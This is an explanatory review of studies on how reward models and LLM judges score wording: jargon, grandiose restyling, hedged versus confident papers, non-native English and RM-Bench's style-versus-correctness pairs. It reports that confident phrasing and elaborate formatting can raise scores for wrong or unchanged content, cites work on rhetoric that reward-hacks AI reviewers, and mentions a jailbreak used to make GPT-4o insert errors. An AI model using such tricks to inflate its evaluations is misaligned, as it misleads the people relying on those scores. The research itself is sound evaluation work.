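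### Reward models don't share people's dislike of jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested technical vocabulary separately in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Their example is an answer about the benefits of exercise. In the plain version, exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight". In the jargon version, it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and, instead of helping with weight, "promotes adipocyte lipolysis".

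The researchers took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer with advanced jargon, and then rewrote the jargon version in simple language, so that both texts being compared were rewrites. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

For pair $i$, let $\Delta s_i$ be the judge's score for the jargon version minus its score for the plain version. The skew is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the judge prefers jargon:

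$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Let $H_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the jargon version and 0 if they didn't. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the judge and the people disagree:

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - H_i\,\bigr|.$$

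The four reward models were close to indifferent to jargon, choosing the jargon version 47.5% of the time on average. People clearly preferred plain language and chose the jargon version 20.9% of the time. The models' miscalibration of more than 50% for jargon therefore does not show that they strongly preferred it.

The models disagreed with people about half the time, as a coin flip would, so their choices were almost useless for predicting which version people would prefer. A judge that always chose the plain version would have disagreed with people only about 21% of the time.

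Whether indifference is a fault depends on the reader. The model was prompted to word the jargon version for a "technically proficient audience", but both the questions and the people who compared the answers came from the general public. For most of them, an answer full of terms like "adipocyte lipolysis" was less useful. A panel of doctors might have chosen differently. The jargon can also add content, as in the exercise example, where the plain sentence leaves out the breakdown of fat cells' stores.

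Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same test on three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges also often disagreed with people, but most strongly about long and vague answers.

### Jargon in the training data

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to label which responses contained jargon in 2,500 pairs from that dataset. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

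This is a small imbalance. If a reward model fitted it with a fixed bonus in the Bradley–Terry formula, the bonus would be

$$\log\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18 \text{ points}.$$

If a plain answer is otherwise one point better than its competitor, a bonus of 0.18 for the competitor lowers the plain answer's chance of winning from 73% to about 69%, so the bonus would rarely overturn a large difference in quality.

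The 54.4% also doesn't show that the raters liked jargon, because in ordinary preference data the response with technical terms may be more accurate or more detailed, or the question may call for those terms. When the researchers varied jargon while trying to keep everything else the same, people preferred the version without it in most pairs. A reward model is trained only on the ordinary data, where jargon and quality can occur together, so it may learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality. This explanation fits the results, and retraining gives it some support, since the models chose jargon less often after training on pairs in which the jargon version loses. But a correlation in the data can't establish what caused the models' original behaviour.

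### Research ideas in grander language

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested a broader kind of impressive wording with their benchmark, SciStyleBench. They took 600 research ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, by making it wordier, more visionary or more confident, or by stressing the idea's novelty or practical value. Others changed the science, by removing supporting detail, introducing a flaw or adding substance. Four combined several of these changes, for example by presenting a flawed idea in confident language.

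Judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did so once with no other information, once with a fixed set of papers from the same field, and once with papers retrieved for that idea.

The benchmark has three measures. The Style Bias Index compares a restyled version with a neutral paraphrase, using a plain version as the reference:

$$\text{SBI} = \text{average of } \bigl|(J_{\text{style}} - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{para}} - J_{\text{plain}})\bigr|,$$

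where $J$ is the judge's score. The Substance Recognition Rate is how often a judge scores the scientifically stronger of two versions higher. The Adversarial Win Rate is how often a good idea in plain language beats a weak one in persuasive language.

Averaged over four general-purpose judges and all three settings, the results were 0.566, 0.504 and 0.554. The averages hide huge differences between judges, as the results without any background papers show:

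| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, lowers the averages a lot. Without it, the average Adversarial Win Rate across the three settings is 0.70. Both rates also count a tie as a failure, so a judge that often gives the two versions the same score will have low rates even if it never prefers the weaker one.

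The Style Bias Index measures instability in a judge's scores, so it can't by itself show that grand language earns more points. The plain score cancels out of the formula, which leaves the average size of the difference between the scores for the restyled version and the paraphrase. Because the formula ignores the direction of that difference, a judge that raises half the scores by 0.5 and lowers the other half by 0.5 gets an index of 0.5, although style gives no advantage on average. Random variation in a judge's scores would also raise the index.

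Some of the instability is legitimate. Clarity scores changed the most, by 1.185 points, but a wordier or more grandiose text can be less clear, so a judge should be allowed to change that score. Feasibility scores changed the second most, by 0.702 points. That change is more worrying, because confident phrasing doesn't make an experiment easier to run.

A low index isn't necessarily a good sign either. OpenReviewer, a model specialised in reviewing papers, had an index of only 0.078 when given the fixed set of papers, but it scored zero on the other two measures. Ji and colleagues conclude that it gave nearly everything the same score. Something similar may explain why retrieved papers seemed to help the general-purpose judges. Their average index fell from 0.73 to 0.32, but their average Substance Recognition Rate also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44.

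When such a judge is used to choose which ideas to fund, the ranking matters more than the score. Restyling changed 4.6% of the top-five list and 15.9% of the top-30 list. Human annotators checked 320 pairs and judged that 93.1% preserved the science and 90.9% had the same quality, so most of the rewrites were fair comparisons. The most heavily hyped versions did worse on both measures. Ji and colleagues also built a module that warns the judge about style. It improved the judge's recognition of substance more than it reduced the index.

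### Complex abstracts and ChatGPT's research scores

In observational data, ChatGPT gives higher scores to research with harder-to-read abstracts. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, studied 99,277 articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of research quality. Three ChatGPT models scored each article from its title and abstract, using the instructions given to the human assessors. The researchers correlated these scores with the abstracts' Flesch–Kincaid grades, which estimate reading difficulty.

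The correlation for ChatGPT's scores was positive and statistically significant in 23 of 34 fields. For expert scores, it was significantly positive in only nine fields and significantly negative in six. In clinical medicine, a smaller sample of 500 articles gave a correlation of 0.329 for ChatGPT and 0.124 for experts. Long words seem to matter more consistently than long abstracts. ChatGPT's scores rose with syllables per word in 28 fields, while longer abstracts scored higher in 22 fields and lower in seven.

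This is weaker evidence than a matched-guise experiment because the abstracts describe different research. A paper on a complicated statistical method may need longer words than a paper on a survey, and ChatGPT may be giving higher scores for the method rather than the wording. Kousha and Thelwall cite earlier work on tourism research in which ChatGPT favoured complex statistics over surveys.

The comparison with experts is meant to address this problem. If complex abstracts came from better research, expert scores should rise with complexity too. But the REF's organisers destroyed the scores of individual articles, so the main analysis gives each article its department's average. That makes the expert scores less precise and tends to weaken their correlations. The smaller sample has a score for each article, but these are Thelwall's own estimates of the article's REF score. Imprecision alone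 wouldn't normally turn a positive correlation negative, however, so it is a less likely explanation for the six fields where experts favoured simpler abstracts.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) shows the same difficulty in a different set of judgments. Technical wording predicted LLM judges' choices with 63.7% accuracy, linguistic complexity with 63.1%, and readability with 62.0%. A simple preference for harder or easier text can hardly explain all three results. Better answers may just tend to score higher on many such measures at once.

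Rewriting the same abstracts in plainer language and scoring them again would be a much better test. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this with whole papers. It found that automated rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, although some of the edits also changed the substance. Such rewriting can make a paper both more polished and more confident. *Style over Substance?* (2026) made these two changes separately.

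## Is it polished English or confident wording that earns the higher score?

Confident wording matters much more than polished English. In *Style over Substance?*, six AI reviewers scored research papers about equally in native-like and non-native-like English, but all six scored confident versions above heavily hedged ones. Most of that gap seems to come from points lost for hedging. Boosters, which are words that express certainty, added little and sometimes lowered the score.

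### Four versions of each paper

The researchers took 504 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. ICLR had accepted half of them and rejected the rest. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper four times, one section at a time. Two versions differed in how native-like the English was, and the other two in how confident the wording was.

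The rewriting instructions drew on linguistic research. The native-like version had to use a wider range of academic vocabulary, set phrases and sentence structures, and the non-native-like version a narrower range. Neither could contain grammatical errors. The confident version had to use fewer hedges and more boosters, and the hedged version the reverse. Every prompt told the model to keep the paper's claims, numbers, technical terms and citations. The researchers illustrate this with a sentence from their own introduction:

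| Version | How the sentence begins |
|---|---|
| Original | Systematically studying such effects is challenging |
| Native-like | Systematically investigating such effects is no straightforward matter |
| Non-native-like | To study such effects in a systematic way is difficult |
| Confident | Systematically studying such effects poses a clear methodological challenge |
| Hedged | A systematic study of such effects appears challenging |

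The researchers then checked that the style had changed as intended. By one measure, the native-like versions ran 63.9 words before their vocabulary became repetitive, compared with 58.0 for the non-native-like ones. The native-like versions also used more advanced words.

For confidence, the researchers counted hedges and boosters. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. Boosters varied less, from 0.7 per 1,000 words in the hedged versions to 1.9 in the originals and 3.2 in the confident versions. So the experiment mainly compares fairly ordinary academic prose with prose that has nine times as many hedges as the originals.

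### Six AI reviewers

Each AI reviewer read one version of a paper at a time and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10 (absolute scoring). The researchers then compared the ratings of the two versions. The table gives the percentage of papers for which each version scored higher. The remaining papers were ties.

| AI reviewer | Native-like | Non-native-like | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
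| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 21 | 40 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 32 | 36 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 | 24 | 19 | 52 | 9 |
| Qwen3 VL | 19 | 17 | 36 | 10 |
| GLM 4.7 | 37 | 34 | 55 | 19 |

Confident wording scored higher 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as hedged wording, and all six differences were statistically significant. For native-like wording over non-native-like wording, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.3, and none of the six differences was significant. Gemini had the weakest preference for confident wording, but its scores were also the noisiest, which would hide part of a real preference. When it reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

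The average score gap between the confident and hedged versions was small, from 0.14 points for GPT-5.5 to 0.78 for GLM 4.7. But a small gap can change a decision when many papers are near the acceptance threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of papers and only the hedged version of 2.8%, so hedging lowered its acceptance rate by about 18 percentage points. Between the native-like and non-native-like versions, its decisions changed about equally often in each direction (7.5% and 8.5%), which looks like noise. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL almost never changed a decision because they gave nearly every paper a passing score.

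Of the three AI reviewers that the researchers compared with ICLR's human reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also agreed best with the humans. Its scores were closer to the average human score than a typical human reviewer's were. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people could therefore have picked one with a strong preference for confident wording.

The reviewers also scored each paper for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. Four of the six gave the versions in more polished, native-like English higher clarity scores significantly more often. Their other scores hardly changed, which is how a reviewer should treat polish. With confident wording, all six gave higher scores for soundness, significance and evidence, although the experiments were the same.

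### Polished but hedged, or plain but confident?

For 126 of the papers, the researchers also combined the two kinds of rewriting. Between a native-like but hedged version and a non-native-like but confident one, all six reviewers gave the confident version the higher score more often, four of them significantly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher 24% of the time and the hedged version higher 4% of the time.

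When both versions were equally confident or equally hedged, native-like wording made a significant difference in only one of 12 comparisons, which could easily be chance.

The combined versions also remove a flaw in the main experiment. The original prompt for native-like English included an instruction to use a wider range of hedges, and the native-like versions had slightly more hedges than the non-native-like ones (2.3 per 1,000 words against 1.5). If the reviewers give hedged writing lower scores, the extra hedges could have hidden a preference for polished English. The prompts for the combined versions left out that instruction, and the reviewers still showed no consistent preference for native-like wording.

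### Were the polished and plain versions too similar?

Reviewers might ignore a difference in polish because it is too small to notice. To test this, the researchers deliberately biased the reviewers by telling them to "place substantial weight on the linguistic style" of a paper. GPT-5.5 then gave the higher score to the native-like version 6.8 times as often as to the non-native-like one. The ratio was 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.9 for Gemma 3 and 2.2 for Gemini. These four could evidently detect the difference, so a failure to notice it doesn't explain their earlier indifference.

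Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7 showed no significant preference even when told to have one. They may have been unable to tell the two versions apart, so their earlier lack of preference is weaker evidence. Any of the six models could also have a preference too slight to detect in 504 papers.

A second experiment found the same pattern with different rewriting models. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR papers, which five AI reviewers then rated. Making the vocabulary and syntax more sophisticated raised the average rating by 0.02 points, and making them simpler raised it by 0.01. More assertive claims raised it by 0.19, while more cautious claims lowered it by 0.35. More formal, technical expression raised it by 0.14, and plainer expression raised it by 0.03.

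Li and colleagues controlled the content less strictly. They let the rewriting models change captions, tables and the interpretation of results, and didn't require each sentence to keep its exact meaning. Their results for assertive and cautious claims may therefore partly reflect changes in content. Such changes seem less likely to explain the near-zero result for vocabulary and syntax.

Neither experiment used writing by real language learners. A model produced the "non-native" papers by imitating a researcher who writes publishable English. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, used emails written by learners of Japanese and versions rewritten by native speakers. Six language models rated the writer of each email, and all six rated the learners lower on every scale. On a five-point scale for how intelligent, competent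 and educated the writer seemed, GPT-5.4 rated learners 0.62 points lower, and Japanese raters rated them 0.57 points lower.

These ratings are of the person, and a reader can reasonably find a learner's email less fluent without marking down its content. But Jadhav and colleagues' judges did mark down essays with non-native phrasing, so the result for research papers probably applies only to English that is already good enough to publish. It also does not cover human reviewers, who may well be less forgiving, since *Style over Substance?* cites preliminary evidence that people give lower ratings to abstracts in non-native-like English.

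### Hedges and boosters tested separately

The confident and hedged versions differed in both hedges and boosters. To separate their effects, the researchers used word lists and simple rules to add or remove one kind at a time, and three of the AI reviewers scored the edited versions. Each cell gives the percentage of papers whose edited version scored higher than the unedited one, then the percentage whose edited version scored lower.

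| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
| Remove boosters from the confident version | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
| Add boosters to the hedged version | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

Adding hedges such as "may" significantly lowered scores for all three reviewers. Removing boosters such as "clearly" had a significant effect only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding boosters to the hedged version also lowered scores for all three. The researchers conclude that the reviewers consistently penalise hedging and that the effect of boosters depends on the context. For instance, a sentence with both "clearly" and "may" could sound confused.

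Some of the apparent penalty for hedging could instead be a penalty for awkward prose, since rules that insert words into finished sentences are likely to produce some clumsy ones. Both kinds of insertion lowered scores. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, added boosters had about as large an effect as added hedges, although the rules added about three times as many hedges. This explanation works less well for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered its scores much more for added hedges than for added boosters.

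Comparisons with the original papers' scores also suggest that hedging lowers scores more reliably than confident wording raises them. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions significantly below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini scored them significantly below. The lower scores from Claude and Gemini may partly be a side effect of the rewriting, which removed every mention of an appendix, because a reviewer may give a paper some credit for details said to be in an appendix.

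### Does hedging change what a paper claims?

The main objection to the experiment is that hedging a claim can change its meaning. "Our method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "our method improves accuracy", so a reviewer might be right to consider it less significant.

The researchers' examples show how easily this happens. In one original sentence, a rewrite "should preserve" a paper's scientific content, which is a requirement. The confident version changes this to "preserves", which is a claim that the rewrite meets the requirement. Later in the same passage, the researchers "evaluate" their rewrites in the original but "attempt to assess" them in the hedged version. A reader could fairly have less faith in a check that the researchers only attempted.

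Automatic checks also found that the hedged versions agreed least with the originals. On AlignScore, which measures whether two texts agree factually and has a maximum of 1, the hedged versions scored 0.895, while the other three scored between 0.963 and 0.982. The researchers reply that AlignScore is sensitive to the hedging words themselves. When they deleted hedges and boosters from the texts and measured again, the hedged versions' score rose to 0.935.

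This reply closes only a little over half of the gap between the hedged and confident versions. More importantly, deleting the hedges before comparing the texts assumes that hedges carry no content, which is what the objection disputes. The second measurement shows that most of the remaining content survived, but not that "may improve" and "improves" make the same claim.

The evidence scores are a better answer. The prompt defined evidence partly as whether the experiments "convincingly support the claims". A weaker claim is easier to support, so with the same experiments, a hedged paper should score at least as well on evidence as a confident one. Yet all six reviewers gave the confident versions higher evidence scores. A change in the claims could justify giving the hedged papers a lower score for significance, but it doesn't explain the evidence scores well.

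The review prompt could also have encouraged the penalty for hedging, because it warned against giving "vague or unconvincing sections" the benefit of the doubt. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 126 papers with a shorter prompt that left out this warning. The confident version still scored higher 8.8 times as often as the hedged version did, compared with 9.0 times under the full prompt.

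### A penalty that disappeared after repairs

Short factual answers make it easier to hold the content fixed. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), LLM judges decided whether an answer matched a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were worded plainly, 91.2% when they contained expressions of confidence (boosters) and 73.7% when they contained expressions of uncertainty (hedges). Hedging had almost no effect on people doing the same task on a smaller sample. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

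However, some of the hedges were extreme. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which sounds partly like a refusal. Some of the boosters were odd too, such as the statement that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds.

*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) shows how much the construction of the hedged answers can matter. Its benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, uses factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer has an assertive version and a hedged version that starts with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably". The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also sees a reference answer.

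In a pilot with five questions, the judge accepted 19 of 20 correct assertive answers (95%) but only 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%). Datta and Baitalik examined the errors and found that some templates produced unnatural or ambiguous sentences, especially in Hindi, which the judge could have misread. After they revised the templates and expanded the benchmark to 320 questions, the judge accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. As with machine-made AAE, faulty rewriting probably produced much of the apparent penalty.

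The result was very different with pairwise scoring, where the judge saw two correct answers, one assertive and one hedged, and could pick the more correct one or call a tie. It picked the assertive answer in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called a tie in the other four. When both answers were wrong, it called a tie in 1,134 of 1,280 cases, so it was capable of calling ties.

The two results are compatible. A judge that can only accept or reject an answer cannot show a slight preference between two acceptable ones, but in a comparison that preference can decide the verdict. It almost never outweighed correctness here, since the judge preferred an assertive wrong answer to a hedged correct one in only 2 of 1,280 cases. But the judge had the reference answer, which makes a wrong answer easy to spot.

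The peer-review experiment did find a penalty with absolute scoring, probably because a ten-point scale can show small differences and a research paper has no reference answer to check against.

The near-unanimous preference may not extend far beyond this benchmark. It comes from one judge with one prompt, and Datta and Baitalik point out that an assertive answer looks more like the short, unhedged reference. The judge also had to choose the "more correct" answer, and "Paris" is arguably better than "I think Paris" when the reference is "Paris". In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two candidate answers more assertive also moved LLM judges' verdicts towards it, but only by about 4 to 11 percentage points with the baseline prompt.

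## When wording and correctness conflict, which wins?

Correctness usually wins when the judge can easily tell which answer is right, but wording can decide the verdict when it can't. Results on RM-Bench, the main benchmark that sets style against correctness, show both outcomes. In 2024, its top-ranked reward model picked the right answer only 46.6% of the time when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted. In 2026, GPT-6 picked the right answer 90.1% of the time in the same setting. RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so it provides only indirect evidence about prestigious-sounding language.

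### Why equally correct answers can't settle the question

A matched-guise experiment compares two equally correct versions of an answer, so it measures how many points the wording adds but not whether those points are worth more than being right. Write $c$ for the points that a judge adds for correctness and $b$ for those it adds for prestige wording (the $h$ and $g$ of the earlier example). The judge picks a wrong, prestigious answer over a right, plain one only if

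$$b > c.$$

For example, imagine a judge that scores explanations of why ice floats from 1 to 10 and adds 1.5 points for prestige wording:

| Explanation | Plain wording | Prestige wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right (ice is less dense than water) | 7 | 8.5 |
| Obviously wrong (ice is heavier than water) | 3 | 4.5 |
| Subtly wrong (ice contains trapped air) | 6 | 7.5 |

The guise effect is 1.5 points in every row. The correct answer in plain wording beats the obvious error in prestige wording, 7 to 4.5, because $c$ is 4. It loses to the subtle error in prestige wording, 7 to 7.5, because $c$ is only 1. A matched-guise experiment could not distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one, because the guise effect is the same in both.

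Real judges don't have a single value of $b$ either. In Jadhav and colleagues' study, judges took up to 1.9 points off informal essays but almost nothing off informal maths answers. The practical question is therefore how often $b$ exceeds $c$ across many prompts. Answering it requires pairs in which the wrong answer is better worded.

### How RM-Bench sets style against correctness

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains such pairs for 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, maths, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, right and wrong. For general knowledge, the researchers used a jailbreak to make it insert factual errors, which people then checked. For maths and code, they sampled answers and checked them with known solutions and automatic tests until they had a correct one and an incorrect one. For safety, the right response refuses a harmful request or helps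 with one that only sounds harmful.

Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's usual style is detailed, with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The researchers had it remove the formatting to make a plain detailed version, and then summarise that to make a concise one. Pairing three styles of right answer with three styles of wrong answer gives nine comparisons per prompt:

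| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is how often the judge picks the right answer when both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is how often it does so when the right answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy is how often it does so when the wrong answer has it. Random guessing would score 50% on all three.

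In one example from a real reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, $b$ exceeded $c$. The model gave 4.48 points to a sentence correctly stating that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" instead. Adding "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. Correctness was worth 0.01 points and the extra phrase 0.19, so the wrong sentence scored higher than the correct one. The phrase would not have changed the ranking if the model had penalised the error by more than 0.19 points.

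### From 46.6% to 90.1%

In 2024, the reward model with the highest average score was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, at 70.1%. On hard pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or more formatted, its accuracy was 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Its accuracy on these pairs was 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, so in those subjects the model scored the wrong answer higher about seven times out of ten.

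Two studies tested newer judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 with Jev, a decision model, on 500 of the prompts. Decision models are AI judges that return a probability for each possible verdict without writing text, which makes them fast and cheap. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested four decision models, including a later version of Jev, on the full benchmark. Their hard accuracy ranged from 73.1% to 82.1%. GPT-6's hard accuracy of 90.1% on the 500 prompts was the highest in either study.

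A reward model trained in the ordinary way can still do as badly as the 2024 models. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026, *Patterning in Practice*) trained one from Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset, as a baseline for a method of reducing the bias. The baseline's hard accuracy was 42.4%.

Running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards turns these accuracies into rough values of $b$ and $c$, with $b$ now standing for the points that a judge adds for length and formatting. If $N$ is the normal accuracy and $H$ the hard accuracy, then

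$$c = \log\frac{N}{1-N}, \qquad b = c - \log\frac{H}{1-H}.$$

| Judge | Tested | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | $c$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B baseline | 2026 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
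| Jev 1.14 | 2026 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 78.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| d1-ultra | 2026 | 92.4 | 89.4 | 82.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 | 2026 | – | 91.8 | 90.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

Style counted slightly more than correctness for Skywork's 2024 model, but less than a tenth as much as correctness for GPT-6. GPT-6 and the two decision models in the table recognise right answers better than Skywork's model does and are less affected by style. These values are rough because the calculation treats all the pairs as equally difficult.

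Comparing the newer models with the 2024 reward models isn't entirely fair. RM-Bench has been public since 2024, so some newer models may have seen it in training. Subramanian also gave the judges a rubric that put correctness first and told them not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone by themselves. The 2024 reward models had no such instructions. Even with the rubric, the four decision models scored 9 to 17 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones.

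A judge can have high accuracy on hard pairs and still be influenced by style. SOLAR had the best hard accuracy among the 20 models with the highest averages in 2024, but its accuracy on easy pairs was even lower. It apparently preferred short, plain answers, which helps when the wrong answer is elaborate and hurts when the right one is. A judge that ignored style would have about the same accuracy on easy, normal and hard pairs.

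Many papers report only an average over the three levels. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), introduced reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. It reports an average of 82.6% for the version based on Qwen3-8B, but Li, Miao and colleagues tested that version and found a hard accuracy of 70.6%. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 92.8% for the version based on Llama-3.1-8B, the highest in its comparison. That model's hard accuracy must be at least 78.4%, since the easy and normal scores can't exceed 100%, but it could be above or below GPT-6's.

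Some state-of-the-art claims also depend on which competitors a paper includes. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes its reward model as state of the art, with an RM-Bench average of 76.1%, but its table leaves out the Skywork-V2 models.

### Where style does the most damage

Style misleads judges most when they have to work out whether an answer is right. On hard pairs, Jev scored 23.4 points below GPT-6 in maths and 21.8 points below in code, but only 0.3 points below on harmful requests that a model should refuse. A judge can tell from the text whether a response is a refusal, but to find an error in a proof or program it has to follow the reasoning. Jev gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. If it misses the error, $c$ is close to zero and a small preference for elaborate answers is enough to decide the verdict.

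The same preference can make a judge look better than it is. On general-knowledge questions, Jev beat GPT-6 by 10.1 points when the right answer was the more elaborate one and trailed it by 9.1 when the wrong answer was. Jev's bias would raise its score on a benchmark in which good answers also tend to be longer and better formatted.

A judge's confidence is not a reliable sign of the problem either. Li, Miao and colleagues found that when Jev gave its verdict a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong 1.5% of the time on easy pairs and 7.9% of the time on hard ones.

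### What RM-Bench can tell us about register

RM-Bench varies length and formatting, but a long or formatted answer need not use prestigious language. It therefore gives no estimate of $b$ for standard dialect, formality or technical vocabulary. The effects in earlier sections also suggest that $b$ differs between kinds of wording. For example, six AI reviewers scored native-like and non-native-like English about equally, but all gave lower scores to heavily hedged papers.

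Differences in length can also involve differences in content. The concise right answers to general-knowledge questions average 40 tokens (words or parts of words), while the formatted wrong ones average 489. In maths, a summary can omit steps that would help the judge check the result. Some errors on hard pairs may therefore reflect missing information rather than a preference for length. Even in the normal pairs, the detailed wrong answers to general-knowledge questions are about 16% longer than the right ones.

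The results for $c$ are more useful, because how well a judge recognises the right answer depends mainly on the judge and the question, and so should matter in much the same way for any kind of wording. With both answers in the same style, GPT-6, d1-ultra and Jev 1.14 still chose the wrong one in about 8% to 15% of pairs, and presumably only just preferred the right one in some others. A small bonus for formal or technical wording could reverse those close verdicts, but even a much larger one would make no difference on questions where the error is obvious.

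### Factual errors against bad grammar

Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2025), a separate work from the similarly titled 2026 study of AI reviewers, came closer to testing register. Crowd workers, experts and LLMs compared machine-generated answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

Here, presentation outweighed correctness. The result is partly about prestigious language, since correct grammar is a feature of standard written English. But grammatical mistakes are not the same as a non-standard dialect, which has its own consistent grammar. A judge could also have a legitimate reason to mark down a very short answer, since it can be less useful.

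Wu and Aji suggest that the problem comes partly from combining everything in one score. They had judges compare answers separately on several dimensions and calculated an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each. This significantly improved LLM evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations, so people may find it hard to separate facts from presentation even when asked. The study appeared in January 2025, and newer judges may be less forgiving of factual errors.

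### Broken reasoning against slang

A test from October 2026 suggests that they are, at least when the errors are blatant. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight decision models with seven LLM judges on CALM, a benchmark of biases in AI judges. In one test, each of 500 questions has two answers that reach the right result, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrites the clearer answer so that its reasoning makes no sense but its result is unchanged. A good judge should now switch to the other answer.

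Beyond the changes expected by chance, the decision models overlooked 1 to 12 broken answers per 100, and the five LLM judges from 2026 overlooked 2 to 10. Among older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked 35, but GPT-4o overlooked only one.

Some of these pairs set register against sound reasoning by accident, because the less clear answers include slang. One correctly works out the price of a pen and ends "it's like the pen's a dollar, dude". The rewritten answer paired with it begins "In the realm of quantum shopping" and mentions unicorn horns and a dragon's scale, so $c$ in the formula is very large. Choosing the slang answer here is weak evidence of what the judge would do if the other answer were formal and contained one plausible mistake.

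The less clear answers aren't all slangy either. Another is absurdly formal, and describes a longer walk as "an elongated duration of ambulation". Before GPT-4-Turbo made the reasoning faulty, all but one of the judges preferred the clear answers to the less clear ones at least 92% of the time. So the judges didn't automatically favour grand language, but the results don't show the effects of slang and pomposity separately.

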